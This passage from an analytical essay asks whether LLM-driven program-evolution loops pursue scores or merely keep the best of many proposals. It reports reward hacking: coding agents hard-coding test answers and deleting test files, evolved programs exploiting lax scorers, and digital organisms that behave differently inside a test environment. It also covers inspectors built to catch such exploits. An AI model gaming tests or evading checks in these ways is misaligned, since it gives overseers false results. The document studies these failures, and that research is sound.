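The circle-packing comparison is less conclusive than it looks. *Simple Baselines* ran ShinkaEvolve with its default prompt and with one containing minimal expert knowledge, keeping everything else the same, including the initial program. But if four successes were spread at random among six runs, all three default-prompt runs would succeed one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with the larger pattern but only weak evidence for it.

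Good hints should help on either account, because a hint can inform an agent or alter a model's output. Bad hints are therefore a better test. In the transaction task, hints about batching steered the search towards worse designs, and without them OpenEvolve found a greedy policy that was 30 per cent faster. An agent that wanted a high score would have dropped the advice after seeing the scores. Georgiev and colleagues observed that AlphaEvolve tries to get the most out of any advice it receives while keeping the gist of it.

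A good starting program can have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues also evolved policies for running jobs on cheap but unreliable cloud machines. They got better results starting from a simple greedy policy than from the best published one, which restricted the search to variations on itself. A rational agent should do at least as well with the better policy, because it can discard that policy and start over.

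The Nikodym hint is the most puzzling because it contained no method, only the size that a good construction could reach. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about eleven times as many points. AlphaEvolve immediately began to find much better sets. On an intentional reading, an agent that learns how much better it could do has a reason to abandon its current approach. On a mechanistic reading, putting *q*^(3/2) in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce constructions from papers about these sets, which contain the same expression. Researchers could test between these readings by giving the target as a plain number for a single value of *q*, which would preserve the incentive but remove most of the textual cue.

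### Seventeen features, five in use

Someone who describes the loop as having beliefs and goals can explain most of these misses by saying that it didn't know about the better method. That explanation is harder to defend for CacheCraft, which evolved rules for discarding a language model's stored tokens, because the code listed the better ingredients.

Each candidate could use 17 measurements, or features, of every token. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes runs that began from a program using five of them, with all 17 documented in the interface. Three features turned out to matter most: the attention a token receives from the most recent part of the text, the average attention in its neighbourhood, and the most attention it receives from any single group of heads. Over five runs of 500 proposals each, no evolved program referred to any of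 the three. (According to the project's pseudocode, the first is a copy of a feature that the starting program already used under another name, so the search really missed two.)

In the first of those runs, the search dropped two of the original five features and adjusted the weights of the rest. The result scored 73.4, compared with 85.1 for ChunkKV, a published method, and 91.2 for a rule that combines the three neglected features. In the other four runs, the researchers varied the sampling temperature and the structure of the archive, but the results were no better.

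Under Dennett's rule, the observer should ascribe knowledge of these features to the loop, since the proposer had the chance to learn about them. An agent that wanted a high score would surely have tried them, because the potential gain was large and testing each of the 12 unused features once would have taken only 12 of the 500 proposals in a run. With 88 per cent of the tokens discarded, the three-feature rule scores 84.7 when it selects tokens one at a time. The best program from these searches scored 68.2 under the same conditions, after the researchers had removed its exploit.

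The mechanistic explanation is that a language model asked to improve a weighted sum tends to change the weights and reuse the names already in it. CacheCraft acted on this idea by rewriting the starting program so that the code the proposer was meant to edit included the names of the neglected features. A single run of 500 proposals then produced a rule that used the neighbourhood average and scored 90.1.

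This comes close to a successful mechanistic forecast, because the researchers changed the program for this reason. But they also restricted edits to the scoring expression, so the proposer had fewer other things to change. With only one run, nobody can tell which change mattered. A later run of 1,500 proposals produced a program that combined all three features, but an exploit soon displaced it.

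The search can fail completely if it starts from an unpromising program. In another experiment, the starting program ranked tokens only by the size of a stored vector, and the best candidate in 500 proposals scored 6.2. SnapKV, a method published in 2024, scores 67.2 even with 88 per cent of the tokens discarded. The loop didn't return this known trick, although it would have raised the score about tenfold.

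The archive's entry rule helps to explain this failure. A candidate had to score at least 45 on a quick test to enter, and none did. The proposer therefore had no partial successes to build on, and each of its 500 attempts had to get from the starting program to 45 in a single step. A system that wanted a high score and remembered SnapKV could have reached 45 by ignoring the starting program.

The search for the rule that CacheCraft eventually published had a much easier start. After reviewing the literature, the researchers put the three features into the starting program themselves, and it scored about 91.2 before the search began. The search changed the weights from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, which added about 0.2 points, so anyone who had read the starting program could have predicted the final one almost exactly.

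CacheCraft's proposer was fairly small, and the researchers think a stronger one might have found the features without help. Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar difference on Nikodym sets, where a cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

### "It wants a high score and knows the literature"

The intentional observer can repair the forecast by supposing that the loop wants a high score *and knows the literature*, so it uses the best method it has read about. This fits the Gaussian and the frequent use of SLSQP, but the prediction depends almost entirely on the added belief. Without assuming that the loop wants anything, we can still predict that a model asked about the Hausdorff–Young ratio will write a Gaussian, because texts about the ratio contain one.

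Saying that the loop "wants" a high score helps an observer predict which method will survive when the proposer writes several familiar ones. In the transaction task, sorting by length and choosing by the cost of conflicts were both ordinary ideas. Choosing by the cost of conflicts gave much better schedules, so an observer who knew this could predict that the loop would keep that method. The observer could also make this prediction from the selection rule.

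The repaired forecast also fails in several cases. A loop that wanted a high score and knew the literature would have used Singer sets without anyone supplying the code, and it would have returned 592 spheres instead of 438. To account for these failures, the observer has to say that the loop knows only the part of the literature that this prompt and this parent program lead it to recall. That is a reasonable description of a language model, but it is also a verbal description of *q*, the probability that the proposer writes each program.

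An observer can sometimes estimate *q* well enough without inspecting the model. If the prompt gives a problem its usual name, and textbooks and public code all solve it in the same way, the model will very likely propose that method. It is even more likely to do so if the prompt or the parent program mentions the method. An observer using these two signs would have expected SLSQP in ShinkaEvolve's circle programs and weighted sums of the same few features in CacheCraft's programs.

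These signs are less useful when the problem is stated in an unfamiliar form. Georgiev and colleagues posed the Hardy–Littlewood inequality as an equivalent question about overlapping intervals. The language models didn't seem to connect it with the published work, and even a large-scale search got no further than 1.508.

A second experiment disguised the problem more heavily. The prompt revealed only that a hidden scorer had something to do with number theory. The task was to prove a lower bound on how common prime numbers are, and good solutions resemble the Möbius function. This function is 0 for numbers divisible by a square larger than 1. For other numbers it is 1 or −1, depending on whether they have an even or odd number of prime factors. AlphaEvolve still found the Möbius function, but its final score of 0.938 fell short of the 0.9926 that mathematicians had obtained by the same approach.

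It would have been hard to predict which disguise would hide more. Perhaps the early scores in the number-theory task favoured a few values that matched the start of the Möbius function, and the proposer completed the pattern from memory. If so, an observer would have had to predict both that the search would produce this cue and that the proposer would recall the function from it.

The observer has to sample the model with the prompt that the loop will use, not just ask it what it knows. A model might describe Singer sets correctly when questioned about them, yet never write them when asked for a difference basis. The mechanistic observer already estimates *q* by sampling in this way.

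### Separating recall from search

The easiest test is to check when a known method first appears in the logs of an existing run. If it appears in the first few proposals, before the scores could have had much influence, it almost certainly came from the proposer's training data. A late appearance is ambiguous. On one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, AlphaEvolve eventually raised its bound from 0.896 to 0.961, but it took a few hours to adopt gradient-based optimisation, one of the most familiar techniques in computing. Gradient methods were obviously in the proposer's training data, so the delay shows only that it didn't use them successfully on this problem until later in the search.

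Researchers could run the transaction task with two models, one trained before Shortest Makespan First appeared and one trained afterwards. Newer models also tend to be better programmers, so the experiment needs comparison tasks whose best methods both models could have read about. Suppose the newer model finds the best method in 18 of 20 runs on the transaction task and the older one in 6, while on a comparison task they find it in 16 and 14. General ability might explain two runs of the 12-run gap on the transaction task, and access to the paper would be a good explanation for most of the other ten.

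*Simple Baselines* makes a more limited argument of this kind. Its Gemini 2.5 models have a training cut-off of January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so they can't have memorised those results. ShinkaEvolve still matched or beat AlphaEvolve on three of nine problems. But the models could have memorised the optimisation methods behind AlphaEvolve's results, many of which are decades old.

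Renaming a problem may not hide it, because the scorer's formula can still identify it. It is better to change the problem until the famous answer no longer works. In the circle task, researchers could replace the square with an irregular polygon for which nobody has published a packing. They should then examine all the proposals as well as the winner, because a proposer relying on memory will keep producing the famous method even though selection removes it for scoring badly.

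If a loop reaches a method that did not exist when the proposer's training ended and was not in the prompt, the proposer can't have recalled the whole method. This would be evidence of search but not of wanting, since keeping the best of many proposals is also a form of search. The researchers would have to decide in advance how close a match must be. For example, AlphaEvolve found MultiMax early in its run if any probe that takes a maximum over tokens counts, but did not find it if the match must be exact, because MultiMax adds up the outputs of its heads equally and AlphaEvolve's version learned a separate weight for each.

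## Does the loop pursue the score, or keep the best of many guesses?

Someone who wants to reach a town will look for another road when a flood closes the usual one, and may drive away from the town for a while to get onto it. A search loop that wants a high score in this sense should find new ways to raise the score when someone blocks the old ones, and sometimes accept a lower score now for a higher one later. A procedure that keeps the best of many guesses doesn't have to do either. The difference matters to an engineer who has just patched a scorer and has to decide how hard to look for the next loophole.

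William James treated this kind of persistence as the mark of a mind in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds a way round. Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path as much as he needs to, whereas the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it reaches the magnet.

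*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents more formally, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. An experimenter can apply this definition to a search loop by changing which programs score well and checking whether the loop returns different ones.

Independent sampling meets both standards, so they are too weak to settle the question. Suppose we draw 200 circle-packing programs without feedback and keep the best, then forbid the winner's method and choose again. We get a different program that serves the same end by a different method, but only because it was already among the 200. Evidence of pursuit has to show that the archive leads to later proposals that depend on earlier scores and that independent sampling would hardly ever produce.

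### What the archive adds to independent sampling

Comparisons between evolution and independent sampling usually allow each the same number of proposals. This favours evolution, because its prompts contain the parent program and part of the archive. In the 600 audited runs, an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample, prompted with only the task description, used 4,000 to 6,000. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* repeats the comparison at equal token budgets, which gives sampling about six times as many attempts, and removes exploits from both sides.

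The table shows evolution's expected best score divided by that of independent sampling. Each range covers the three search methods.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
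| PRISM | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

With gpt-5-mini, evolution's lead over sampling was 5 per cent or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead on one of those 12. The lead was larger on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. AdaEvolve's fivefold lead on transaction scheduling shrank to 2 per cent once the team removed the exploit.

The archive helped much more with Gemini than with gpt-5-mini. Over the same nine combinations, the ratios average 1.30 for Gemini and 1.02 for gpt-5-mini (1.07 over all 15 of its combinations). The value of feedback therefore depends on the proposer as well as the task.

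These figures probably understate what evolution can do. The comparison stopped when the pool of independent samples ran out, at about a fifth of the tokens the evolutionary runs used. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, whereas doubling the number of samples had added less than half a per cent on three of the five tasks.

A small percentage lead can also mean a large difference in difficulty. EvoX's best circle packing scored 2.636, so a ratio of 1.04 puts the best independent sample at about 2.54, roughly the score of the five-by-five grid with one extra circle. The 4 per cent lead was therefore most of the difference between an easy layout's score and the record, and the last doubling of the number of samples did not reduce it.

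The Heilbronn results are the clearest evidence that the archive matters. According to Oved and colleagues, an average run of 200 proposals scored between 0.029 and 0.030, depending on the method. The published ratios imply that the best of several thousand independent samples scored less than 0.027, although the samples used about five times as many tokens as the run that used the most. On this problem, then, the loop does more than keep the best of many independent guesses.

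The loop could still be doing something much simpler than pursuing a goal. If small edits to a good arrangement of points often produce a slightly better one, repeatedly editing good programs will raise the score. This is hill climbing, which requires only a proposer that makes varied edits and a selection rule that keeps the better results.

A search may find high-scoring programs even without preferring better parents. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* tests independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. The sequential method generates a batch of programs, then prompts the model for another batch using a random selection of the programs that ran successfully. It uses scores only to pick the best program at the end. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the sequential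 method did so on six.

On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and the sequential method 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve. The sequential method did at least as well as the others even though it ignored the scores of earlier programs when choosing which to develop. An agent that wanted a high score would surely use those scores. Having working programs to build on seems to have helped, but favouring the high-scoring ones wasn't necessary.

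This comparison is limited because it includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and because ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of Gemini 2.5 models while both simple methods used only the strongest. The choice of model can greatly affect the score. Independent sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 on circle packing, so the score of about 2.54 in the other experiment probably reflects what gpt-5-mini tends to write rather than a limit of sampling in general.

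### Long runs and fresh starts

If a loop kept finding new approaches whenever it got stuck, one long run should usually beat several short ones. Oved and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of proposals between more runs and longer runs. With 8,000 proposals, the best run length on the three systems tasks varied from 40 to 171 proposals, although the runs continued to 200. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

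EvoX and OpenEvolve used the same proposer and scorer in this experiment, so saying that both wanted a high score doesn't explain why one benefited from long runs and the other from fresh starts. The difference must come from how they choose parents and build prompts.

*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* reports a similar experiment on programs that fit linear relationships to data. The researchers divided 200 generations among one, two, five or ten ShinkaEvolve runs, and also drew 200 independent samples. On one task, the program from the single long run was 1.15 times as fast as the best independent sample and 1.23 times as fast as the best program from two half-length runs. The two runs with feedback therefore did worse than sampling without it, which suggests that luck accounts for much of the difference between settings.

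On the other task, all the evolutionary settings performed similarly, and the best were one long run and ten short ones. A single run beat the best of 200 samples by a factor of 1.16. The prompt made a larger difference than the archive. When the researchers gave the model a very basic starting program and less context, 200 independent samples produced nothing better than it on either task. The researchers also counted generations instead of tokens in these comparisons, so sampling may have had less computing power.

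### Removing the language model

Another way to test whether the loop pursues the score is to keep the selection and replace the language model with random edits. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) did this for quantum error-correcting codes in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*. Such a code stores *k* logical qubits, the units of quantum information, in a larger number of physical qubits. Its distance, *d*, is the smallest number of physical qubits where errors can change the stored information undetected. A useful code needs both *k* and *d* to be high.

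The loop evolved programs that generate codes. Each search method's score was the sum of the largest *k* it found at each of eight code sizes and shapes. The best language-model search scored 704 after evaluating about 213,000 codes. A genetic algorithm that made mechanical edits to the same kind of program, such as changing a number or duplicating a block of code, scored 1,037 on average after evaluating only 14,000.

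The comparison scored codes only on *k*, and the genetic algorithm's random edits scored higher than the language-model search. But all the genetic algorithm's winning codes had a distance of 2 or less, so they couldn't correct even one error, while the language-model search found codes with a distance of 12. If a high score were a sign of wanting one, the genetic algorithm would have wanted it more than the language-model search did.

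The language model's better codes don't necessarily show that it understood the task's real purpose either, because its scorer included an estimate of distance and the genetic algorithm's did not. Cruz-Benito and colleagues note this difference and the unequal evaluation budgets, and caution against strong conclusions. A fair comparison would give both methods the same scorer and number of evaluations.

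### Blocking a route during the search

The most direct test of persistence is to close each loophole as the system finds it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, using 72 simulated rule systems for matters such as airline tickets, drug patents and bankruptcy. A language model wrote a strategy in ordinary prose, and a second model determined its outcome and score. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and later strategies that broke that rule earned nothing.

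The experiment compared four methods, each with 60 attempts per rule system. The first drew independent samples without adding any rules. The second repeatedly prompted an unchanged model with the growing list of rules. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model combined and altered high-scoring strategies. The fourth trained the model by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found. The historical systems contain loopholes that people found in real regulations, while the synthetic and fictional systems contain planted ones.

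| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 54 | 44 | 61 |
| Unchanged model shown the new rules | 43 | 46 | 51 |
| Evolutionary search | 53 | 52 | 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61 | 52 | 52 |

Evolutionary search did clearly better than independent sampling only on the synthetic systems. The second row is stronger evidence against the intentional account. On the historical systems, the model that saw the new rules found fewer loopholes than the same model sampled without them. An agent that wanted points and knew which loopholes were closed should have looked for others and found more. The way loopholes were counted may partly explain this result, because one strategy can use several at once. A rule against the first loophole could have eliminated strategies that would also have counted towards the others, and independent sampling faced no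 such restriction.

Reinforcement learning gives better evidence of persistence. When Liu and colleagues tested every method's strategies against the same growing set of rules, the loopholes found by reinforcement learning survived longer than those found by evolutionary search. They also extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five historical systems, and the model kept finding new loopholes. Some later strategies used an earlier trick, reworded to comply with the new rules.

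But the scores didn't rise at the same rate. The highest scores came at iterations 0, 1, 12, 36 and 50. By the final iteration, no strategy passed the checks in four of the five systems. Reinforcement learning also changes the model, so even its successes are weak evidence of what a standard search loop will do.

The published evolutionary procedure scores each new strategy against the current rules but has no step that rescores the old ones. A strategy could therefore remain a parent after a new rule had made it worthless, which could make the loop look less persistent than it is.

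The same thing could happen in a search for programs. Suppose an engineer repairs the transaction scorer during a run in which an exploit has scored 21,277 and legitimate schedulers about 4,300. If the archive keeps the old scores, the loop will continue to draw the exploit as a parent and the repaired scorer will reject most of its offspring, so the loop will behave like the filings pressed against the card. If the engineer rescores the archive, the exploit drops out and the search continues from the legitimate programs. We could equally say that the loop "wants" a high score in both cases, so we can't use that description to predict which will happen.

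The quantum-code search came closer to Romeo's detour. It initially converged on codes built from two identical polynomials, which can have a very high *k* but always have a distance of 2. The scorer's distance estimates for these codes were far too high, up to 14 for one of them. Cruz-Benito and colleagues say the language model moved away from identical polynomials after receiving low scores. But more than half of the 154 code descriptions from the first three searches belonged to another family with a high *k* and a true distance of only 2 or 4. The scorer overestimated these distances too, giving 24 for one code whose distance was 2.

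An observer could reasonably describe this as finding a new way to score high after losing an old one. The mechanistic explanation is that the scorer measured *k* exactly and overestimated distance most when *k* was high, so any family of high-*k* codes that was easy to write would score well. The search could therefore reach the second family without having learned anything from the first.

Researchers could separate these explanations using Cloudcast, whose scorer has two known loopholes. Once a run exploited one, they would close it, rescore the archive and let the run continue. They would then compare the continued runs with fresh runs that used the repaired scorer from the start. If the loop had learned from the first exploit to look for weaknesses, the continued runs should find the second loophole more often. Each loophole produced the winning program in only about 2 per cent of the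 audited runs, so detecting even a doubling of that rate would take more than a thousand runs of each kind.

### Accepting a lower score for a later gain

The loop selects each candidate by its own score, not by the scores of later programs that build on it. Suppose one change to a program lowers its score by one point, but a second change would then raise it by ten. If the proposer makes each change once in 50 attempts, it makes both together once in 2,500. A loop that keeps only its best program needs both changes in the same attempt, because it discards any program with the first change alone.

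With a larger archive, the loop can make the two changes separately. If the weaker program stays for 30 cycles and has a 1 in 40 chance of becoming the parent in each, the loop has a 53 per cent chance of drawing it at least once. If it stays for only five, the chance is 12 per cent. An equally weak program that led to no improvement would have the same chance of being drawn.

In one of the load-balancing searches that Cheng and colleagues ran with ShinkaEvolve, the winning program assigns a model's experts to graphics processors in a zigzag. Suppose six experts have loads of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there are three processors. The program assigns the first three experts to processors 1, 2 and 3, then reverses direction and assigns the next three to processors 3, 2 and 1. Each processor ends up with a load of 7. Without the reversal, the loads would be 9, 7 and 5. The program can calculate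 each expert's place directly from its position in the list, which is much faster than searching for the least busy processor each time.

When the zigzag first appeared, it brought no gain and sometimes made the balance worse. The improvement came later, when programs used the same layout at several stages of the calculation instead of only the first. The final program took 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 693 for the starting program.

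The loop had several ways to keep the zigzag without anticipating its value, even though keeping it resembles an investment in hindsight. ShinkaEvolve favours novel programs and those with few offspring when it chooses parents. It also adds six other programs from the archive to each prompt, so an idea can reappear even when its program is not the parent. The proposer could also have written the zigzag again from scratch, since dealing items out in alternating directions is a familiar way to balance groups.

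The same search spent many iterations changing how it copied experts. It tried extra copies of the least-used experts, then of the popular ones, then copies in proportion to load. These changes rarely helped, and the search ended up with the obvious rule of copying only overloaded experts. If keeping the zigzag showed foresight, then continuing these experiments showed poor foresight. A simpler explanation is that the loop tolerated many changes with no immediate benefit, and one of them turned out to be useful.

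The language model could still contribute some foresight. It might predict that the zigzag would work at other stages and develop it, even though the program containing it scored no better than its neighbours. ShinkaEvolve's periodic advice could also recommend an idea before it raised the score. To test for foresight, researchers could take logged prompts that contained the early zigzag program, replace its score with a lower one, and check whether the proposer still extended the layout. They would also need to repeat the test with ideas from the same run that never led to a higher score, to see whether the model favoured the promising idea or extended whatever it saw.

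Engineers can also build credit for future gains into the scorer. In the least-squares project, a program had to reach the required accuracy on all 20 training problems. The researchers wanted nearly working ideas to survive, so they gave partial credit to programs that failed instead of giving them all the same very low score. A program that fails on one problem scores between −6 and −5, while one that fails on all 20 scores −25. The starting program scores about 0. The loop can then improve a fast but unreliable method one problem at a time. Each step raises the score immediately, so the search never has to go through a lower score along the way.

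## Does the goal belong to the loop, the language model or the evolved program?

People who say that a search "wants" a high score seldom say who or what has that goal. It could belong to the whole loop, to the language model that proposes programs, to the program that the loop evolves, or to the designer who wrote the scorer and started the run. Each possibility leads to different predictions, and an engineer who assumes the wrong one may make a fix that changes nothing.

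The scorer for the transaction task accepts schedules that leave out most of the transactions. The controlling code could stop showing scores to the proposer but still use them to choose parents. If the goal belongs to the loop, selection would still keep any exploit that turns up. If it belongs to the proposer, exploits should become rarer, because the model would have no scores to guide its proposals. A finished scheduler would behave as before, since running it doesn't involve the prompt. The designer wanted a fast database and used the score only to find one, which is why designers throw out exploits when they notice them.

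Suppose the prompt also tells the proposer to put the purpose of the task above the score. A proposer that wanted points above all would behave as before, but one that wanted to do what its user asked would write fewer deliberate exploits. It might still make just as many mistakes, and selection would still keep the ones that scored well. Google Cloud's suggested sentence about invalid solutions relies on the proposer wanting to do what its user asks.

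### Mother Nature and the cactus

Evolutionary biologists face a similar ambiguity. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha separates two ways of describing evolution in terms of goals. Type 1 descriptions treat a product of selection, usually an organism, as the agent. In these terms, a cactus has the goal of surviving, and its spines are a strategy for keeping herbivores away. Type 2 descriptions treat natural selection itself as the agent, as when people say that Mother Nature chooses the best traits.

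Okasha concludes that type 1 is often justified but that type 2 tends to cause confusion, according to Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees, because type 2 has too often led people to think that natural selection is aiming at something. The biologist Andy Gardner (2019) is more accepting of talk of agents in general. He points out that logical problems that most people can't solve become easy when restated in terms of agents with goals, so biologists who think this way are more likely to notice interesting patterns. Veit replies that scientists' use of a concept doesn't prove that it is useful.

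"It wants a high score" is type 2 when "it" means the loop and type 1 when "it" means an evolved program. The case against type 2 is weaker here than in biology, because a search loop has a target written in code, while natural selection has no stated target. But Okasha also argues that no theory guarantees that natural selection maximises fitness, and a similar warning applies to the loop. If the loop always keeps its best program, its best score will never fall, but nothing guarantees that it will reach the highest score available.

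For type 1, Okasha requires *unity of purpose*, meaning that an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Some flowering plants lack this unity in one respect, because genes in their mitochondria make them male-sterile, which helps those genes spread but is not a goal of the plant. Wilson doubts that this requirement can settle many cases, because human agents also have conflicting purposes, and one can always still count the plant as an agent by saying that it "tolerates" the sterility.

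### What does a loop select for?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a more basic objection to the Mother Nature metaphor. Hearts pump blood, and they also make a thumping noise. If the two always occur together, the same animals survive whichever one we say selection favoured. A breeder could select for pumping by having pumping in mind, but natural selection has no mind. Fodor concluded that nothing in the process makes it selection for pumping rather than for noise. In a passage quoted on Steven Poole's blog Unspeak, Fodor writes "There is, after all, no Mother Nature" and demands a literal account to replace the metaphor.

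Fodor's *Against Darwinism* traces the problem to a conflict between Darwin's theory and explanations that are *intensional* (with an *s*), meaning that their truth can depend on how they describe a thing. For example, someone can want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet the worst driver in town, even if the mayor is that driver. In Fodor's view, the truth of a claim about what was "selected for" also depends on the description used, but the process of selection is not sensitive to descriptions.

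Dennett, who often calls natural selection "Mother Nature", had already answered a related complaint in *Granny versus mother nature* (1996). Fodor had argued that no theory of meaning could rest on evolution, because natural selection contains no representations. Dennett replied that the great merit of Darwin's idea is that it explains how meaning can arise, in small steps, from things that have none. A different reply is that causes settle the question, since an animal could live with a silent heart that pumped but not with a noisy one that didn't.

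With a search loop, anyone can run this test by giving the scorer a program that has one property but not the other. In 117 of the 120 transaction runs, the winning program produced a schedule that was both short and complete, so we can't tell from the winners alone whether completeness mattered. But the score goes up when the scorer is given an incomplete schedule. The loop was therefore selecting for short schedules, complete or not, in all 120 runs, including those in which no exploit appeared. This is a literal account of the kind Fodor demanded, and it refers only to the scorer's code and the selection rule.

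The test also works on parts of a program. Late in Kramár and colleagues' search for probes, the best programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention". Deleting a comment leaves a program's score unchanged, so the comments can't have raised scores directly. But the proposer's prompt includes them, so they may influence the next edit. A comment could spread because it leads to better offspring, or just because the language model tends to copy it. To find out which, researchers would have to delete the comments from some parents and compare the edits that follow.

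### Exploits without a language model

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary searches that used no language model. In one of the oldest, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for creatures that walked, but got tall, rigid ones that fell over.

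GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, produced two cases closer to the ones in this field. In the first, researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg returned a program that always output an empty list, which counts as being in order. In the second, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files when it ran, and that program and all the others then got perfect scores.

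The deleted files distinguish two possible holders of the goal, the evolved program and the loop. A program that wanted to leave more offspring than its rivals would gain nothing by giving them all perfect scores. That outcome would be almost ideal for a loop that wanted high scores, but it also ruined the search, because selection cannot favor any program when all have the same score. The simplest description is that an edit happened to delete some files and the tests had no rule for missing files.

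Charles Ofria's experiment fits type 1 much better. He worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete with one another, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test didn't detect how fast they copied themselves outside it.

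Ofria then randomised the inputs. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could outbreed its slower rivals. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent. An observer who imagined creatures trying to breed while an inspector watched might have foreseen both tricks, although nothing in the organisms represented an inspector. Only Ofria clearly wanted anything, and he wanted to keep out organisms that copied themselves faster.

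These cases show that blind variation and selection can produce exploits, so finding one in an archive is not evidence that the language model was trying to get a high score. Evidence about the model has to come from what it writes before selection.

### Proposers that may have aims of their own

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents without an evolutionary loop. Each agent had ten minutes to solve a hard programming problem. Its directory contained the test script and at least 70 per cent of the test cases, with their answers, and the agent could read or edit every file there. The researchers hid the remaining test cases and didn't tell the agents about them.

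On 145 problems with sound tests, explicit cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers to test cases once. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so three times, and Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. All three models are now well behind the best available. Across the three agents, 132 attempts ended in a legitimate program that failed the visible tests. An agent whose only goal was to pass those tests could have copied the answers from the file next to its own. Some may have run out of time before finding that they couldn't solve the problem, but "the proposer wants a high score" still predicts these results poorly.

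Some of the misbehaviour didn't improve the score, so an observer who expected every odd action to serve the score would not have predicted it. Two of the three programs in which Claude Code hard-coded answers still failed the visible tests, because the answers covered only a few cases. Gemini deleted the test files in five runs after its program had already passed. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to training that taught the model to clean up its own test files.

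The rate also depends on what counts as cheating. Claude Code submitted 30 programs that Gabor and colleagues class as heuristic, such as one that solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for large ones. Counting these as cheating would raise its rate from 2 to 23 per cent. But many of them may have been honest best efforts, since 24 of the 30 failed the visible tests.

Nine further problems had tests that rejected some correct answers. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but for one input the tests accepted only one of the endless valid pairs, 20250126 and 1. A correct program was therefore likely to fail. On these nine problems, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. With so few problems the rates are very uncertain, and four out of nine is compatible with a true rate from 14 to 79 per cent. But the contrast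 with the other 145 problems is large, which suggests that these agents usually try to solve the problem and are much more likely to aim at the tests when solving it isn't enough to pass.

In another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the problem statement, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 passed this way on about 0 per cent of the contest-style problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5 per cent. They suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. If so, whether an agent cheats depends on the task as well as the score. But instructions had a limited effect. The agents in ImpossibleBench were told not to alter test cases, yet they did so more often than those in EvilGenie.

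### Screening what an agent writes

A coding agent inside a loop can repeat such behaviour hundreds of times, and selection can reward it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper's inspector, which is meant to guard against this behaviour when the agent can read and modify the evaluation code.

The screening also helps to show where the exploits come from. Flagged programs never become parents, so they can't multiply through the archive. Yet in one pair of screened runs, the inspector still flagged an average of 26 of the 338 programs that gpt-5.2-codex wrote. Unless the inspector had missed some exploits that then became parents, the model must have written these afresh while working from legitimate programs. This suggests that the model is the source of the exploits, but it doesn't show why the model wrote them.

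In two other runs, the agent could also query a database of earlier attempts and their scores. In those runs, 17 per cent of programs were flagged, compared with 8 per cent without the database. The history may have helped the agent work out what the scorer rewarded, but with only two runs of each kind, the difference could also be chance.

After the researchers excluded the exploits' impossible scores from the unscreened runs, the best remaining packing still scored 2.63599, the same as in the best screened condition. The agent may have found that packing before the exploits took over. Or it may have gone on improving real packings while the selection rule favoured invalid ones, in which case the proposer and the loop were working towards different results. The order of events in the logs would help to decide between these explanations.

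Screening changes which goal we would ascribe to the loop without changing the proposer. An unscreened loop keeps the highest-scoring program, while a screened one keeps the highest-scoring program that the inspector accepts. The inspector flagged none of the programs from the smaller model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, but the model's best score was lower with the inspector (2.62721) than without it (2.63598). The researchers attribute the difference to the inspector's use of the token budget, which left the proposer with fewer attempts.

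### A proposer that declines a loophole

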